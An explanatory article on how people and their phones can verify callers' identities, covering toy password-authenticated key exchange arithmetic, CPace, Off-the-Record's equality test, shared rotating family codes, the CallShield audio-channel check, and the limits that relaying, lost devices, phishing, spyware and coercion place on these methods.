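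Password-authenticated key exchange, or PAKE, lets two devices confirm that their users typed the same word without giving anyone data they could use to test other words. Newer Wi-Fi networks use a PAKE to protect their passwords. A toy version needs only powers and remainders. Every number in it is the remainder after dividing by 23, while a real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long.

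1. Both phones turn the word into a number by the same public rule. Suppose "panoramic" becomes 4.
2. Anna's phone picks a random exponent, 3, and sends $4^3 = 64$, which leaves a remainder of 18. Her mother's phone picks 5 and sends $4^5 = 1{,}024$, which leaves 12.
3. Each phone raises the number it received to its own exponent. Anna's phone calculates $12^3$ and her mother's calculates $18^5$. Both get 3, because both have calculated $4^{15}$.
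4. The phones prove to each other that they have the same result, for example by exchanging hashes of it with different labels attached.

Suppose an impostor guesses "Biscuit", which becomes 9, and picks the exponent 3. It sends $9^3 = 729$, which leaves a remainder of 16. The mother's phone calculates $16^5$ and gets 6, but the impostor calculates $12^3$ and gets 3. The check fails, and the impostor learns only that "Biscuit" is wrong. To try another word, it has to start again with the mother's phone, which can count the failures.

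A listener who records the exchange learns even less. Modulo 23, both $4^3$ and $9^{10}$ equal 18, so Anna's message could have come from either word. The hashes in step 4 do depend on the word, but to test a candidate word against them, the listener would have to solve a mathematical problem that is trivial with 23 and infeasible with the numbers real systems use.

*CPace, a balanced composable PAKE* (Abdalla, Haase and Hesse, 2026) specifies a full protocol of this type, which uses elliptic curves instead of ordinary powers. Each side sends one message to establish the key, and an attacker gets at most one guess per interaction. The table shows how much this limit matters for a 20-bit secret, which has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ equally likely values, about as many as a six-digit code. The hash figures assume one ordinary processor.

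| What the adversary does | Result |
|---|---|
| Takes part in one PAKE run | 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success |
| Takes part in 100 PAKE runs | about a 1 in 10,500 chance |
| Tests a recorded fast hash | tries every value in about 0.1 seconds |
| Tests a recorded hash that takes 2 milliseconds | tries every value in about 35 minutes |

Even one word from a list of 7,776 would be a reasonable secret for a PAKE, if the phones stopped after a few failures.

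An adversary can still relay the messages between the two phones, and the check will succeed. But the adversary doesn't learn the key the phones have just created. If the phones encrypt the rest of the call with that key, the adversary can only pass on sound it can't understand or change. The encryption also prevents a takeover from outside the phones. Neither protection applies if the phones do the check in a separate app while the conversation continues on an ordinary line. Abdalla and colleagues let applications include a description of the connection in the calculation, so that the two sides get the same key only if they agree on which connection they are using.

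A company with millions of customers shouldn't use this kind of PAKE, because its server would have to store each password or something equivalent. Abdalla and colleagues recommend a different variety for such companies. In the longer term, quantum computers could solve the mathematical problem behind the exchange and open recordings made today. CPace includes measures to slow such an attack. *Hybrid Post-Quantum Password Authenticated Key Exchange* (Wood, 2026) combines CPace with a second exchange meant to resist quantum computers.

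### The equality test in Off-the-Record messaging

Off-the-Record messaging, a 2004 encryption system for chat programs, has a similar test for people who are already chatting. Its encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages, but Anna might have set up the encrypted chat with an impostor instead of Ben. Users could rule this out by comparing long strings of characters over another channel, but few bothered. In 2007 the developers added an easier check. Anna types a question and its answer, Ben sees the question and types his own answer, and the software reports only whether the two answers match.

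Let $x$ be Anna's answer as a number and $y$ be Ben's. Each program hides its answer behind a random exponent, $r$ for Anna and $s$ for Ben, and sends

$$Q_A = g^{r}h^{x}, \qquad Q_B = g^{s}h^{y},$$

where $g$ is a fixed public number and $h$ is one that the two programs have just created together. Dividing the first by the second gives $g^{r-s}h^{x-y}$. Further messages let the programs raise this to a random power that neither of them knows, and then remove the part that depends on $r$ and $s$. What remains is a power of $h^{x-y}$. It equals 1 if the answers are the same, and is otherwise a random-looking number from which neither side can work out the other's answer.

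This makes questions about shared memories much safer. If Ben asks what went wrong on the camping trip, an impostor posing as Anna gets one guess and no hints, and an impostor posing as Ben can't get the answer by asking for it. The software also mixes the identities of both encryption keys into $x$ and $y$, so the test fails if someone sits between two separate encrypted chats and relays it.

But the answers have to match exactly, including capitalization. "The tent caught fire" and "we burned the tent" would count as different, so the test suits one-word answers, which are easier to guess. The test also doesn't help if the answer is in Anna's messages.

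### Codes that change every 30 seconds

Authenticator apps generate the six-digit codes that many websites ask for at login. The app and the website share a long random key, and both combine it with the current time to calculate the same code, which changes every 30 seconds. Someone who learns a code can't use it for long, and can't feasibly work out the key from it.

Eden (2026), in *Your family should have a shared two-factor authentication code*, suggests that families use such a code to check callers. Everyone scans the same QR code together, which puts the same key on each phone. When a caller says he is Bob, Alice asks him for the first three digits of the current code, and he then asks her for the last three. Both have to give digits because a scammer who only had to check them could say "correct" to anything.

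A caller who guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three digits right, which Eden considers acceptable. Three digits protect less well against a single guess than a random word from a list of 7,776, but a recording of the call is useless a minute later. Reading out all six digits would cut the chance to 1 in a million, but Alice would then have to wait for the next code to prove herself to Bob.

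Relaying defeats the scheme, as Eden acknowledges. An adversary with both people on the line passes Bob's three digits to Alice and Alice's to Bob, and each believes the other is genuine. It may not need both on the line at once, since it could call Bob as Alice, ask for the first three digits, hang up and call Alice as Bob, all within 30 seconds. Websites can limit the damage by accepting each code only once, as NIST requires, but one relative can't know that another has just heard the same code.

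If a family shares one key, a brother can use it to pretend to be his sister, just as he could with a shared code word. Schneier on Security's *Pairwise Authentication of Humans* (2025) presents a tool that avoids this by giving each pair of people their own key. The two sit at the same computer, scan a QR code each, and later identify themselves by reading out a full six-digit code. The software stores all the keys, which makes separate secrets practical even in a large group. Companies also use rotating codes. Cloudflare's *Time-Based One-Time Passwords for Phone Support* explains how the company's customers can identify themselves on an emergency phone line, and Pogorelec's *Product showcase* (2026) describes an app that verifies callers with rotating code words.

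### A check hidden in the sound of a call

*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the phones do the check through the call itself, so nobody has to read out digits. The system hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech by changing the sound very slightly. It needs no internet connection and no change to the phone network, but both people must install it and share a random key in advance.

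When Anna calls, her phone sends a brief signal in her voice, and her mother's phone answers with a random 128-bit challenge. Anna's phone calculates a keyed hash from the challenge and the shared key, then sends back 128 bits of the hash. Her mother's phone does the same calculation and compares the results. A recording of an earlier call is useless because the challenge is new each time. An eavesdropper could test guesses at a code word offline, but the key is far too long to guess this way.

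The hidden channel carries 25 bits a second, and error correction expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits, so the challenge and the response take about 20 seconds each. The whole check took 63 seconds on average and never accepted a caller without the key. It succeeded 99.2% of the time on clean audio with up to two retries, and more than 95% of the time under common kinds of distortion.

These results come from recorded conversations played through simulated phone channels, so the check could perform worse on real networks. The mother also has to wait a minute for the result before acting on anything she hears, which is a long time during a fake kidnapping call. Anna's phone proves its identity to her mother's phone, but not the other way around.

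Rabhi and colleagues assume that the adversary has no keys and can't hijack a call. The second assumption matters because nothing in the response identifies the line it travels over. Someone who forwarded the sound between two calls could probably relay the check, but they would first have to get Anna's phone to start it.

### When the phone becomes the proof

People don't know the key in an authenticator app the way they know a code word. Anna couldn't recite hers, and she can't pass the check without her phone. Someone who has her unlocked phone can pass without knowing anything about her. In Eden's words, "You have verified the code, but not the person." Rotating codes and CallShield therefore prove possession of a device, and NIST classes code generators and cryptographic keys as "something you have".

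If an adversary copies the key from one phone, it can calculate every later code for everyone who shares that key. The family would probably notice if a phone were stolen, but not if its key were copied. An adversary with the full record may already have the key. A relative who takes a screenshot of the QR code puts the key into the photo library, where an AI can read it, and some apps back up their keys to the cloud. NIST also warns that an old phone may still hold keys when its owner sells it.

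A lost phone is just as much of a problem. Eden's post opens with a common scam message, in which a supposed child writes from a new number because the old phone is broken. A real daughter who has lost her phone can't give a code either, so her family needs another way to check her. An impostor will claim to have lost the phone to get that check instead. If the check is the dog's name, the rotating codes have added very little security. NIST makes the same point about accounts, where the procedure for replacing a lost device is often the weak point.

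A memorised secret can still protect the device. NIST describes authenticators that work only after the owner enters a PIN, which stays on the device. It allows at most ten wrong entries in a row, which gives someone guessing a random six-digit PIN a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The person on the other end of the call never hears the PIN, so they can't repeat it.

### Phishing, spyware and force

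In phishing, an attacker steals a secret by posing as the party entitled to ask for it. NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant only if the protocol itself prevents an impostor from getting the secret or a valid response, without relying on the user to spot the fake. Passwords fail this test because a user can type one into a fake page, which gives the attacker everything needed to log in. One-time codes also fail because the user copies them by hand and nothing ties a code to one connection, so a fake site can relay it to the real one before it expires.

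The methods that qualify have a device calculate an answer that works in only one place. The device may include the website's verified name in the calculation, as passkeys do, so an answer that a fake site obtains doesn't work on the real one. Or it may sign an identifier of the encrypted connection, so the answer doesn't work on any other connection. People can't do either calculation in their heads. A password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) also avoids sending the password, but only if the user enters it in the right program, because a fake page with an ordinary text box would receive the whole password.

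None of this helps if the adversary controls the device. Spyware can record the code word as Anna types it, even if the PAKE is sound, or wait until she has passed the check and then act in her name. One-time words and answers worked out in the head hold up better if a login is recorded, because what the spyware captures won't work next time. But the spyware can still change what Anna sees and hears during the current call.

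An attacker can also target the person instead of the technology. Someone under threat will read out the right digits. NIST's examples include people who tell their password to a supposed system administrator, or to a colleague who says the boss needs it. A scammer may not need the secret at all. If a fake police officer convinces Anna that her mother's savings are in danger, Anna will ring her mother from her own phone and give the right word. Her mother could use every check to confirm that the caller is Anna and still lose the money, unless she also questions the request.
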